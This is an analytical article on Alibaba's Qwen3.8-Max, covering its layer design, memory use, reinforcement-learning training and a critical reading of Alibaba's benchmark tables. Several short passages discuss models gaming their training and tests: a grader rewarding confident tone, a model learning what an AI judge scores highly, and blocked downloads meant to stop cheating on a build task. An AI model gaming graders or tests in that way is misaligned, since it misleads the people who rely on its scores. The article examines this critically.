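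After Alibaba retired the preview, it redirected requests under the old name to the finished Qwen4-Max and charged the standard rate for them. Alibaba Cloud warned personal subscribers that these requests might cost more than before. A team that had been paying 20% of the standard rate could see its price rise fivefold if it left the old name in its settings.

General release came on 16 November, five days after the preview opened. TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026) gave the new model's size as 2.4 trillion parameters, the same total as Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba kept the weights closed and said it planned to release smaller Qwen4 models as open source.

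The summary of Stan's article contrasts this decision with "earlier Qwen flagships", which implies that Alibaba had long opened its best models. But Qwen3.8 is the only Max model whose weights Alibaba has opened, and the Qwen team itself described it as the first of that class to get an open release. The contrast makes more sense if "flagship" means the largest open model of a generation, such as the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model released in February 2026, but Qwen4-Max belongs to the Max class.

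That release, which DeepLearning.AI called a strategic shift in August, looks more like an exception by December. The most likely explanation is commercial, since Alibaba still had a cloud business to protect from rival hosts and in November no longer had K3's launch to respond to. Safety may also have been a factor. Stan reports that Alibaba removed training data meant to improve the new model's skill at cyberattacks, and a developer worried about misuse has a reason to keep control of the weights. Neither explanation is documented.

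## How the model is built and trained

Qwen3.8 has the same basic design as Qwen3.5, which Alibaba released in February 2026. In the model card for the downloadable version, Qwen lists the network's dimensions in enough detail to trace a token through it and to check whether the two published sizes, 2.4 trillion parameters in total and 95 billion active, are consistent.

### The path of one token

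The model first looks up the token in a table with 248,320 rows, each holding 8,192 numbers. This list of numbers then passes through 92 layers, each with two parts. The first part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the second processes the current token by itself. Both add their results to the list instead of replacing it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a second large table to get a score for every token that could come next.

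The layers form 23 groups of four. Each of the first three layers in a group starts with Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a memory of fixed size. The fourth starts with gated full attention, which can use every earlier token. In all four, a mixture-of-experts block follows. *Qwen/Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B*, vLLM's guide to running the model with its open-source program, also lists 69 Gated DeltaNet layers and 23 full-attention layers. It adds that the model's configuration file still names the Qwen3.5 architecture.

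The largest open Qwen3.5 model has 60 layers in 15 groups with the same pattern, according to SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5*. It has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active. Alibaba therefore made Qwen3.8-Max about six times as large without changing the basic design, and the active share stayed close to 4%.

Each mixture-of-experts block contains 512 experts and a router, a small matrix that turns the token's 8,192 numbers into one score per expert. The ten experts with the highest scores process the token, and the block combines their results, giving more weight to the higher-scoring ones. An additional shared expert processes every token. Each of the 92 blocks has its own router and experts, so a single token uses 920 chosen experts and 92 shared ones in total.

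The routers and experts develop together during training. Nobody assigns each expert a subject such as law or chemistry, and the way work is divided among them need not match any human category.

### What full attention stores

In a full-attention layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value from each token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far. The better a key matches, the more its token's value contributes to the result. This lets the model retrieve a name or a number from much earlier in a document.

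The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the software running the model stores them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. The cache grows with every token, and so does the work of comparing each new query with every stored key.

Attention layers run many such comparisons in parallel, in units called heads. Qwen3.8 has 64 query heads per full-attention layer but only four heads for keys and values, so 16 query heads share each stored key and value. This makes the cache one-sixteenth the size it would be if every query head had its own keys and values.

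"Gated" means that the layer multiplies its attention output by numbers computed from the current token, which can reduce parts of the output almost to zero. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) compared several positions for such a gate and found clear benefits from placing it directly after the attention step. In models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, the gate removed the "attention sink", a tendency for the first few tokens of a text to receive a disproportionate share of attention.

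### How Gated DeltaNet works

The other 69 layers compress earlier tokens into tables of numbers that stay the same size however long the text gets, instead of keeping a key and value for each token.

The simplest method of this kind, linear attention, adds each new key-value pair to the table. Nothing ever leaves, so the entries eventually blur together. In *Gated Delta Networks* (2024), Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh combined two remedies that other researchers had used separately. One lets the whole memory fade. The other, the delta rule, corrects the entry stored under a particular key. Their update for each token is:

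Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ αₜ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

S is the table, or matrix, that serves as the memory. The subscript t marks the current token, k and v are its key and value, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The network computes α and β, both between 0 and 1, from the token. α sets how much of the old memory is kept, and β sets how strongly the new value overwrites the old one. To read from the memory, the layer multiplies S by the token's query.

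The same rule can be rearranged to show the correction:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ (vₜ − αₜ Sₜ₋₁ kₜ) kₜᵀ

The part in brackets is the difference between the new value and the value that the faded memory already returns for this key. If the two values match, the difference is zero and the layer writes nothing.

Suppose the memory holds the value 10 under some key, and a new token brings the same key with the value 4. Linear attention would add the two and return 14. With α and β both at 1, the gated delta rule replaces 10 with 4. With β at 0.5, the rule moves the value halfway to 4 and returns 7. If α is also 0.9, the old value first fades to 9 and the result is 6.5. A value stored under an unrelated key would also fade by 10%, but the correction would not affect it.

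Each table's fixed size limits how much it can store. Keys interfere with each other unless they are perpendicular, and each key in these layers of Qwen3.8 has 128 numbers, so a table can hold at most 128 keys without interference. The model has many tables, but a text of a million tokens still contains far more than they can store exactly.

Yang and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters and tested whether each could retrieve a number hidden in a long text made of essays. With 4,000 tokens of text, Gated DeltaNet, which combines fading with the delta rule, succeeded 92.2% of the time, against 18.6% for the delta rule alone and 56.2% for Mamba2, which has fading but no delta rule. With 8,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet's success rate fell to 29.6%, perhaps partly because the training texts were only 4,000 tokens long.

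On retrieval from real documents, an ordinary attention model averaged 37.0%, Gated DeltaNet 30.6%, and a model that mixed Gated DeltaNet with attention 39.0%. Yang and colleagues limited the attention in their mixed model to the most recent 2,000 tokens, which was enough to cover the shortened documents in this test. Qwen3.8's 23 full-attention layers have no such limit. The experiment supports mixing the two methods, but it can't show how well a model more than a thousand times larger retrieves facts from a million tokens.

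Tests of different ratios of linear to attention layers favoured three to one, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning that examines Qwen3.5. Equal numbers of the two layer types wasted memory, and seven to one weakened recall. The guide also reports that removing the linear layers raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, more than 35,000-fold, while removing the attention layers raised it about 82-fold. It therefore calls the linear layers the backbone of the network, but the comparison is uneven because there are three times as many linear layers to remove.

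### Memory for a million tokens

Each full-attention layer in Qwen3.8 stores four keys and four values per token, each with 256 numbers. At two bytes per number, that comes to 4,096 bytes. The 23 full-attention layers together need about 94 kilobytes per token, or 94 gigabytes for a million tokens. If all 92 layers used the same kind of full attention, they would need 377 gigabytes.

The Gated DeltaNet layers also need memory. If each of the 128 value heads in a layer stores one 128-by-128 table of numbers, the 69 layers hold about 145 million numbers, or 0.29 gigabytes at 16 bits per number.

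| Tokens in context | Keys and values in 23 layers | Fixed memory in 69 layers | Keys and values if all 92 layers used full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.09 GB | 0.29 GB | 0.38 GB |
| 262,144 | 24.7 GB | 0.29 GB | 98.8 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 94.2 GB | 0.29 GB | 376.8 GB |

The design saves no memory on a short question, because a Gated DeltaNet layer takes up as much space as the keys and values of about 1,000 tokens. The saving approaches three-quarters as the text grows, which suits agentic work, where the model has to keep long files and the results of many earlier steps in its context.

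These figures are for one conversation, but a company running the model serves many at once. In one configuration, vLLM had room for 25 simultaneous requests at the full 262,144 tokens, or 506 at 9,240 tokens. Long contexts still use a lot of memory because the 23 full-attention layers store data for every token.

The model has a native context window of 262,144 tokens. Qwen says users can extend it to about a million tokens, which is the default in the hosted Qwen3.8-Max.

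Alibaba's tests of Qwen3.5 suggest that the design also saves time. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* reports that the 397-billion-parameter model produced text 8.6 times as fast as the older Qwen3-Max with a context of 32,000 tokens, and 19 times as fast with 256,000. Replacing most of the full attention should give an advantage that grows with the length of the text, as this one does. But Qwen3-Max was a much larger model, with over a trillion parameters, so the difference can't be due to the new layers alone.

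### Drafting several tokens ahead

A language model normally runs the whole network once for each token it writes. Qwen trained Qwen3.8 to predict several tokens ahead. A small added part of the network drafts the next few tokens, and the full model checks them all in one run. If it accepts them, it has produced several tokens in little more time than one normally takes.

*What Broke & Why* says that this technique, speculative decoding, "falls flat" on Qwen3.5 because of its mixture of layers. vLLM measured large gains on Qwen3.8, but they depended on how many tokens were drafted at a time and how busy the machine was. Drafting three tokens raised the speed of a version compressed to four bits from 133 to 304 tokens per second for a single user. Drafting one token raised speed by only 3.4% with one request at a time, and made the system 23% slower with 256 because the extra drafting competed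 with other users' work.

### Do the parameter counts add up?

Readers can also estimate both parameter counts from the dimensions in the model card, without using the totals Alibaba announced. The estimate assumes that each expert consists of three matrices, that both kinds of attention have an output gate as wide as the output, and that the model uses separate tables for input and output tokens. All three features are common in models of this type.

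Each expert has three matrices connecting the token's 8,192 numbers to an inner layer of 2,048, which gives it 3 × 8,192 × 2,048 parameters, or about 50.3 million. Multiplying by 512 experts and 92 layers gives 2.37 trillion. The shared experts, attention layers and tables bring the total to about 2.42 trillion. The 512 experts in each layer therefore account for roughly 98% of the model's parameters, and most of these experts are unused for any given token.

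For the active parameters, only 11 experts per layer count.

| Part of the model | Active parameters |
|---|---|
| 11 experts in each of 92 layers | 50.9 billion |
| 69 Gated DeltaNet layers | 30.2 billion |
| 23 full-attention layers | 9.6 billion |
| Tables for reading and writing tokens | 4.1 billion |
| Routers | 0.4 billion |
| Total | about 95 billion |

The result matches Alibaba's figure. It also supports the assumption about the gates, because without them the total would be only about 83 billion. The published number fits only if Alibaba counted the whole reading table, although a token uses just one row of it.

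The table also shows why the model uses 4% of its parameters for each token even though the routers select only 2% of the experts. Nearly half of the active parameters are in parts that every token passes through.

The published files allow a check on the total without these assumptions. vLLM lists the 16-bit version at 4.45 tebibytes, or about 2.45 trillion parameters at two bytes each, so Alibaba's July statement about the model's size was correct. This count is about 26 billion higher than the calculated total, and one extra layer with its own experts, used for drafting tokens, would account for almost exactly that difference. The files contain no parameters for processing images, so the hosted model, which accepts images, may be slightly larger.

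### Training on text and images together

According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, Alibaba trained both Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8-Max on text and images from the start of pretraining, instead of adding an image component to a model already trained on text. Alibaba says this helps the model check its own work visually. For example, after writing the code for a web page, it can look at the rendered page and correct a misplaced button.

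Alibaba disclosed more about this stage for Qwen3.5 than for Qwen3.8. Its Qwen team says on GitHub that Qwen3.5 was trained on "trillions of multimodal tokens". According to Alibaba Cloud, the data covered more languages and more science than before and was filtered more strictly. Training on mixed text, images and video ran almost as fast as training on text alone. The resulting models outperformed Qwen's earlier, separate vision models of similar size, but Alibaba had also changed the data and the architecture, so the comparison doesn't show how much the joint training contributed.

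It is unclear how much of this carries over to Qwen3.8. Qwen describes the new model as built on Qwen3.5's "architectural foundation", which refers to the design and does not specify whether Alibaba used the same data or trained the larger network from scratch.

### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

After pretraining, Alibaba trained the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grading system scores the result, and the training adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. Each attempt takes place in an environment made up of a task, the files and tools for doing it, and a way to grade the result.

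Alibaba varied the environments by task, workspace and harness. Tasks ranged from single jobs to work that would take several days, and workspaces ranged from one file to nested folders. Each harness had its own tools and installed skills. Three task lengths, three kinds of workspace and five harnesses, for example, would give 45 combinations, each of which could have more than one task.

Varying the harness matters because a model that always trains with the same tools may learn patterns specific to those tools instead of the job, and then do worse when a customer uses different ones. In May, Alibaba Cloud had already advertised Qwen3.7-Max as consistent across harnesses. For Qwen3.8-Max, the team published a chart showing similar results in five harnesses, including its own QwenWork, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The Decoder's *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon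 AI tasks* (2026) reproduced the chart. The results are Alibaba's own, but anyone with access to the model can repeat the comparison.

One reward system graded all of these tasks. It ran code to see whether it worked, scored text and rendered images against written criteria, and used AI agents to inspect the results of longer jobs. Running code is a fairly objective check on a program with good tests, but a legal memo or a slide presentation has no such tests, so its grade depends on the criteria and on the model applying them. If the grader gives higher scores to a confident tone or a tidy layout, the training will reward those qualities whether or not the work is correct.

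A model can cheat even on automatic tests. When Qwen evaluated Qwen3.8-Max on building a software project from a description, the company blocked commands that could download the finished project from the internet. It has not published a similar account of the safeguards in its training environments.

The last piece was a data balancer, which made training more stable by keeping the mix of tasks, difficulty and harnesses similar from batch to batch. A batch made up mostly of easy tasks, or of tasks from one harness, would push the parameters in a different direction from the next batch.

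Alibaba showed the effect by plotting an internal index that combined the model's scores on a group of benchmarks. The Decoder describes the group as more than ten benchmarks in one place and as dozens of internal and public ones in another. As Alibaba added environments and computing power, the index rose from 0.474 to 0.725. It peaked at around 4,000 environments and then dipped slightly.

The large rise makes it plausible that this stage of training accounts for much of the model's skill at long tasks. But the index mixes different tests, and Alibaba has not explained how it combined them, so the rise from 47% to 73% can't be read as a rise in the share of tasks the model completed. For a similar chart in February, Alibaba named all five benchmarks behind Qwen3.5's result. Some tests in the new index were Alibaba's own and may resemble the environments the model trained in.

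The chart also can't separate the effect of more environments from that of more computing power. Alibaba said in its launch statement that it increased the two together. The dip at the end could mean additional environments had stopped helping, or it could be ordinary variation between measurements.

### What Alibaba has not disclosed

Alibaba has described its methods but given few figures. It has not published how many tokens Qwen3.8-Max trained on, where they came from, how much computing power the training took, or the model's knowledge cutoff (the date its training data ends).

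The missing information matters most for judging the benchmark results. If the training text included questions from a public benchmark, the model could repeat the answers without being able to solve similar problems. Without a published knowledge cutoff, outsiders have to guess which tests are too new to have been included, or write new questions themselves.

The amount of computation used in training would show how efficiently Alibaba reached its result. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so Qwen3.8 would require about 5.7 × 10²⁴ operations for every ten trillion tokens. Alibaba has not said whether it used ten trillion tokens or several times as many. The rule also leaves out reinforcement learning, which may have been a substantial part of the total computation.

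Parameter count is a poor guide to a model's rank. Alibaba says the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 performed as well after pretraining as a Qwen3-Max model more than twice its size. Qwen3.8-27B has about one-ninetieth as many parameters as Qwen3.8-Max, but it scored 52 on an independent index, compared with 58 for the larger model. Models of the same size can also score differently. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* that Qwen4-Max, whose main network also has 2.4 trillion parameters, scored higher than Qwen3.8-Max on an Alibaba test with only 71 billion of them active.

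Alibaba's own chart shows the same thing within a single model. Qwen3.8-Max's score rose from 0.474 to 0.725 during reinforcement learning, which changes the values of the parameters but not their number.

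## Alibaba's own scores, read against its claims

Alibaba published its first scores for Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August, 15 days after claiming it was second only to Claude Fable 5. The main table has 31 rows and covers Qwen3.8-Max, Qwen3.7-Max and three American models: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Qwen repeated the table in the model card for the downloadable version. Alibaba did not calculate an overall rank, but readers can calculate one from the rows.

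### Counting the rows

The count below compares Qwen3.8-Max with each rival separately. The model with the higher score wins the row by any margin, equal scores are a tie, and rows where the rival has no score are excluded. Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks, gives each model a pass rate and an overall score. Qwen3.8-Max and Opus 4.8 have the same pass rate, but Qwen has the higher overall score, so that row is split.

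| Compared with | Qwen3.8-Max leads | Trails | Ties | Split | No rival score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 17 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 31 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Alibaba's scores, Qwen3.8-Max leads Fable 5 on seven benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 2.1, PaperBench, QwenSVGBench, WideSearch, IFBench, PLawBench and PRBench-Finance. It ties Fable 5 on two, GPQA Diamond and PRBench-Legal.

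Alibaba was right to put Fable 5 ahead of its own model. Second place is less certain because the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol depends on the counting method. If gaps of less than two points count as ties, Qwen3.8-Max leads Sol by 11 rows to 9. Without the five benchmarks that Alibaba labels as its own, Sol leads by 13 to 9. In the 24 rows with scores for all four current models, Fable 5 has an average rank of 1.7, Sol and Qwen3.8-Max are tied at 2.5, and Opus 4.8 is at 3.3. Alibaba's figures therefore support a shared second place among these four models.

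| Benchmark | What it measures | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 | Qwen3.7-Max | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Work at a computer's command line | 84.6 | 88.8 | 84.6 | 74.5 | 86.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Changes to real software, often across several files | 80.0 | 64.6 | 69.2 | 60.6 | 67.7 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Long, newly written programming tasks | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 | 21.6 | 56.6 |
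| FrontierSWE | Very demanding software projects | 88.8 | – | 70.0 | 40.7 | 73.5 |
| PaperBench | Writing code to reproduce AI research papers | 88.8 | 90.5 | 80.3 | 64.8 | 93.0 |
| JobBench | Professional work done by an agent | 57.4 | 45.4 | 48.4 | 31.3 | 53.4 |
| HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) | Expert-level exam questions, here without tools | 53.3 | 47.2 | 45.7 | 41.4 | 43.6 |
| IFBench | Following exact instructions | 63.5 | 72.7 | 62.2 | 79.1 | 82.8 |

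Some reporters took the July claim to be about coding, but Alibaba's figures support that version less well than the general one. In the 12 coding rows, Qwen3.8-Max trails Fable 5 eight to three and leads Sol six to four, but ties Opus 4.8 at six each. Its overall lead over Opus comes mostly from office work, law, finance and health.

Many of the gaps are also tiny. Qwen leads Sol 75.1 to 74.0 on AndroidBench, a difference of about one task out of 95. On Automation-Bench, it leads Opus by a tenth of a point, which is less than one task out of 600.

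### Images, documents and video

The 31 rows contain no tests with images. The Qwen team's release post, which the browser company Tabbit republished in translation, has a second table with 55 rows on images, documents and video. These results apply only to the hosted model.

In this table, Qwen3.8-Max leads Fable 5 in 34 rows and trails in 14. Two rows are split and five have no Fable score. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, it leads in 45 rows and trails in 9, with one split. These scores support Shuai Bai's July claim about the model's visual understanding, and Alibaba could have claimed first place if its July ranking had been about reading images.

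Qwen3.8-Max does less well against Fable 5 when it has to act on what it sees. It trails in nine of the 12 rows for visual agents and coding, which cover tasks such as operating a phone or rebuilding an application from its screens. Its largest leads are in narrower skills, such as the perception test Dense200, where it scored 87.0 and Fable scored 31.1. This table is more useful to a buyer who needs to extract text from scanned documents than to one who wants an agent to run a computer.

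### The improvement over Qwen3.7-Max

Alibaba's figures support its July claim of progress, especially in coding and office work, far better than they support its claim to rank second only to Claude Fable 5. Qwen3.8-Max scored higher than Qwen3.7-Max in all 31 rows.

The gains vary by category, as Alibaba had predicted. Excluding the two rows with Elo ratings, the average gain is about 19 points in coding, 12 in other agentic work (using the pass rate for Agents' Last Exam) and 6 in general tests. The largest single gain is on DeepSWE, from 21.6 to 56.6, followed by FrontierSWE and PaperBench. The score on JobBench, which tests office work, rose from 31.3 to 53.4.

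The DeepSWE result is especially persuasive because models are less likely to have seen the solutions during training. The company Datacurve built the test from 113 new tasks that never became part of the public projects they concern, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Qwen3.8-Max scored below all three American models on this test, so Alibaba's best evidence of progress also weighs against a clear second place.

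On the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, the new model scored 92.6 and the old one 92.4. The difference is less than half a question, averaged over several runs, and is too small to matter. All the current models score between 92.0 and 94.1, so the test can barely separate them. HLE scores have plenty of room to rise, but the new model gained only 2.2 points. Alibaba improved the model much more at working through long tasks than at answering hard questions, which fits the company's emphasis on reinforcement learning in agentic environments.

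The SWE-bench Pro, GPQA Diamond, HLE and IFBench scores for Qwen3.7-Max are the ones Alibaba Cloud published in May. For SWE-bench Pro, the company used its own harness in May but names Claude Code as the harness in August, so part of the seven-point gain may come from the harness. A change of harness is very unlikely to explain the 35-point gain on DeepSWE.

Alibaba also changed which tests it reported. Its May post highlighted competition mathematics and translation, but neither appears in the 31 rows. The model may have improved in those areas too, but "better in every row" applies only to the rows Alibaba chose to publish.

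### Different harnesses for different models

Qwen3.8-Max's scores come from Alibaba's internal runs, but Alibaba took some of the rival models' scores from leaderboards and other companies' announcements. The models in one row therefore did not always run under the same conditions, and The Decoder's description of the scores as results of internal runs is only partly correct.

Alibaba's Terminal-Bench 2.1 comparison uses scores from three different harnesses. Alibaba ran Qwen3.8-Max in Claude Code and averaged ten attempts. For Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, it used results from Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1 Benchmark*, which come from the Terminus 2 harness. For Sol, it used OpenAI's own score from the Codex harness.

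On the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, Fable 5 scored 83.1 in Claude Code and 80.4 in Terminus 2, and the older GPT-5.5 scored 83.4 in Codex and 78.2 in Terminus 2. The margins of error are about two points. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) gives Sol 85.77 in Terminus 2, three points below the figure in Alibaba's table. The choice of harness could therefore account for both Qwen's two-point lead over Fable and its two-point deficit to Sol.

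Alibaba's choice of scores was generous to its rivals, though. It said it had used their best published scores across harnesses, and its 84.6 for Fable is higher than either figure on the official leaderboard. It left out the 91.9 that R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) lists for GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, but in that mode several agents work together, so the comparison would have been unfair to the other models.

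On DeepSWE, Alibaba ran its model in two harnesses and reported the higher score, which came from Claude Code. The public leaderboard uses mini-SWE-agent for every model. Taking the better of two results raises a score on average, even if the harnesses are equally good, because scores vary randomly between runs. Alibaba could reply that customers also choose whichever harness works best for them. Even with the higher score, Qwen3.8-Max came last of the four current models, and it may be further behind the others than the table shows.

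Qwen3.8-Max's lead on WideSearch, a test of broad information gathering, is more doubtful. Qwen scored 81.9 and Fable 81.2, but Qwen ran in Alibaba's own harness, Qwen-Agent, while the external models ran in Claude Code. A small advantage from the harness could produce a lead of that size.

Alibaba also ran many of the tests in Claude Code, which is Anthropic's product. Alibaba therefore gave up any advantage from using its own harness, and Anthropic's models may have gained one. The choice may have hurt Sol, which OpenAI pairs with Codex. Sol came last of the four current models in all three of Alibaba's in-house tests where Claude Code is the named harness, but first on SkillsBench, where Alibaba ran it in Codex. The tasks were different, so this comparison can't prove that the harness was responsible. Still, three of Qwen's 13 leads over Sol come from those Claude Code tests.

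### The corrected SWE-bench Pro

As in May, Alibaba says in a note on SWE-bench Pro that it corrected faulty tasks and evaluated all the other models on the corrected set. That claim is hard to reconcile with the scores. The table lists 80.0 for Fable 5 and 69.2 for Opus 4.8, the same scores as in Anthropic's system card, which R&D World (2026) reproduces. Sol's 64.6 is the score Willison quotes as self-reported.

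Three models rerun on a changed test would be very unlikely to all match their old scores to the decimal. Alibaba probably copied the published scores and ran only its own model on the corrected tasks. It may also simply have carried the note over from the May post.

Correcting a test usually raises scores, because models can then solve tasks that flaws in the test had made them fail. When the maintainers of Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of its 89 tasks, most of the model and harness combinations they compared improved, one of them by 12.1%. If only Qwen was tested on the corrected tasks, the comparison favours it. Qwen still trails Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in this row, so only its three-point lead over Sol is in doubt. That lead matters because the overall count is 13 to 14.

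Repairing a faulty benchmark is reasonable, because a model shouldn't lose points for failing an impossible task. Alibaba could settle the matter by publishing the list of corrected tasks and its rivals' new results.

### In-house benchmarks and AI judges

Alibaba labels five of the 31 benchmarks as its own. QwenSWEBench covers software engineering, QwenQoderBench the experience of using Qoder, QwenReactBench building web applications, QwenSVGBench drawing with code, and CoWorkBench long office and professional tasks. A company can tune its model to its own tests, even without meaning to, because its engineers see the results throughout development. Outsiders can't check the questions unless the company releases them.

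The results do not look rigged in any simple way. Fable 5 came first on four of the five tests and Sol on the other. Opus 4.8 beat Qwen3.8-Max on both QwenSWEBench and QwenQoderBench, so Alibaba reported that two Anthropic models did better than its own at work meant to resemble use of an Alibaba product. The five tests mainly affect the comparison with Sol, adding four leads and one loss for Qwen3.8-Max.

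In-house tests are also legitimate, because public benchmarks go out of date quickly and a company knows what its customers use its models for. They are a problem only when they help support a claim about the whole industry.

For QwenReactBench and QwenSVGBench, software renders the model's output, an AI judge compares it with a competitor's, and the results are converted to Elo ratings. On QwenReactBench, Qwen3.8-Max scored 1724, Sol 1564 and Fable 1770. On the usual Elo scale, the judge would therefore prefer Qwen's work to Sol's about 72% of the time and Fable's to Qwen's about 57% of the time.

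Qwen does not name the judge for these two tests. If the judge was a Qwen model, it may have favoured a familiar style. Qwen3.8-Max may also have learned during reinforcement learning what this kind of judge scores highly, which would raise its score above what human customers would give it.

For three other tests, Alibaba used another company's model as the judge. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro graded PLawBench, on legal work, and $OneMillion-Bench, on expert tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 graded PaperBench, where Qwen3.8-Max scored 93.0, the highest score in the table. There is no obvious reason an Anthropic model would favour Qwen over Fable 5, so this is one of Alibaba's more credible wins. But Alibaba used the Code-Dev version of the test, which grades the code but doesn't run it to check whether it reproduces the paper's results.

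IFBench relies less on a judge's opinion, because a program can check whether the output follows the instructions. Artificial Analysis describes 58 kinds of constraint on the output. Qwen3.8-Max beats Fable by 19 points on IFBench, its largest lead over Fable in the main table, but Qwen3.7-Max was already well ahead of all three American models. Following such constraints is useful, for example when other software has to read the output, but the older model was not second in the world despite its lead on this test.

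### Fallbacks in Fable 5's scores

According to the first note under the table, Fable 5's results may include fallbacks, which are answers Opus 4.8 gave after Anthropic's filters flagged a request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results. Text in a file can therefore trigger a fallback even when the instruction is harmless.

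What happens next depends on how the tester reaches the model. In Claude Code, Opus takes over automatically, and testers have to search a separate log to find out. Through the API, the model refuses unless the tester has set up a fallback. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI gave Fable 5 93.18% on GPQA Diamond with fallbacks and 55.56% when it counted refusals as failures. Alibaba's score for Fable 5, 92.6, is close to the first figure, so Alibaba evidently did not count refusals as failures, although doing so would have made Qwen look far better by comparison.

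Fallbacks can still lower Fable's scores, because Opus is usually the weaker model. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, R&D World lists 84.3 for Fable and 88.0 for Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports that Fable switched to Opus in 20.9% of its attempts. Qwen's 86.6 falls between the two scores, so its lead over Fable probably comes more from Anthropic's safeguards than from Qwen being a stronger model.

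PaperBench may have a similar problem, since Anthropic also filters some requests about developing advanced language models. Alibaba has not published how often fallbacks occurred in any row.

Whether this is unfair depends on the purpose of the comparison. Customers who buy Fable 5 also get its filters, so a score that includes fallbacks measures the product they use. It is weaker evidence of which company has built the more capable model. Alibaba's claim was about available models, so its treatment is defensible.

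The table isn't consistent, however. For HLE with tools, it gives Fable 64.5, but R&D World lists that score for Mythos 5 and has none for Fable. In the image table, Alibaba acknowledges that the ScreenSpot Pro score shown for Fable belongs to Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model. These substitutions probably favor Fable over Qwen.

One of the blank cells also hurts Qwen. Alibaba left Fable's score on Agents' Last Exam empty, although OpenAI had published a comparison, which Willison quotes, in which Sol scored 53.6, 13.1 points more than Fable. That implies 40.5 for Fable, well below Qwen's 52.4, so filling in the cell would have given Qwen an eighth lead over Fable.

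Of Qwen3.8-Max's seven leads over Fable, the four on PaperBench, IFBench and the two legal and financial tests are the strongest, though fallbacks may have affected the PaperBench result. The Terminal-Bench lead depends on fallbacks and harnesses, the WideSearch lead depends on harnesses, and QwenSVGBench is Alibaba's own test.

### Models missing from the table

The July claim covered every available model, but the table includes only three from other companies. Kimi K3 is the most important omission, since it was already publicly available to download a week before Alibaba published its scores. Gemini 3.5 Pro and Grok 4.5 are missing too, and the image table includes only the older Gemini 3.1 Pro.

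Claude Opus 5, which was not among the rivals listed in July, is also absent. Its absence matters less for the original claim than for readers in August. Alibaba may not have had time to test it, but people were already comparing the two models on price. In *阿里正式发布Qwen3.8 其中最大尺寸模型Qwen3.8-Max预计下周开源*, a report on the launch, the Zhejiang Daily reporter 祝 (2026) compared Qwen's price with that of Opus 5.

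These gaps matter more because the missing models were not clearly weaker. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reported that both K3 and Opus 5 ranked above Qwen3.8-Max on an independent front-end coding leaderboard.

### Sixteen days on oh-my-cli

Alibaba also presented several long tasks that the model had completed by itself. These tasks show whether a model can keep making progress for days, which short tests miss. But the accounts come from Alibaba, which selected the successes and didn't report how many attempts failed.

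For oh-my-cli, the model had to build an agent framework that could improve itself. It turned requests from users and ideas from other projects into numbered issues, assigned them to itself, wrote the code, tested it and merged the changes. By 30 July, after about 16 days, the project had 265 commits (saved sets of changes) and 151 issues.

The numbers measure activity, and a developer can produce many commits by repeatedly fixing their own mistakes. Better evidence would be the share of changes that worked, the faults that remained, or how many people chose to use the program. Alibaba does not report giving any other model the same assignment, so the project does not help to rank Qwen3.8-Max.

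Counting back 16 days from 30 July also puts the start at about 14 July, before the preview. In its account, Alibaba does not say which build did the work or whether engineers replaced it partway through.

### Reproducing a research paper

In another run, the Qwen team gave the model a paper on choosing training data for language models and some graphics processors, but no starting code. The model worked for about 125 hours, wrote 7,600 lines of code and ran 33 rounds of training. According to the team, it spent the first 37 hours reproducing the paper's six main conclusions. It then tried 18 ideas of its own and found a method that raised the score on AIME24, a mathematics competition test, by another 2.7 points.

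The reproduction is more impressive than the improvement. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the 2.7-point gain amounts to less than one problem. Picking the best of 18 attempts also produces an apparent gain even if none of the ideas works. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of 18 useless ideas will beat the true baseline by about 2.7 points on average. The release post gives no margin of error for the gain. A second test on problems not used to choose the method would show whether the improvement was real.

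A competition on Alibaba's Tianchi platform provides a clearer comparison with people. The model had 24 hours to build a system that recognises what online shoppers want from their messages and screenshots. Over 45 submissions, it raised the system's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.853 and beat 458 of 526 human teams. Alibaba wrote that it "outperformed human participants", which is true of most teams, but 68 did as well or better. Repeated submissions let the model adjust its system to the contest's scoring, which is normal in such competitions.

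### Designing a smaller circuit

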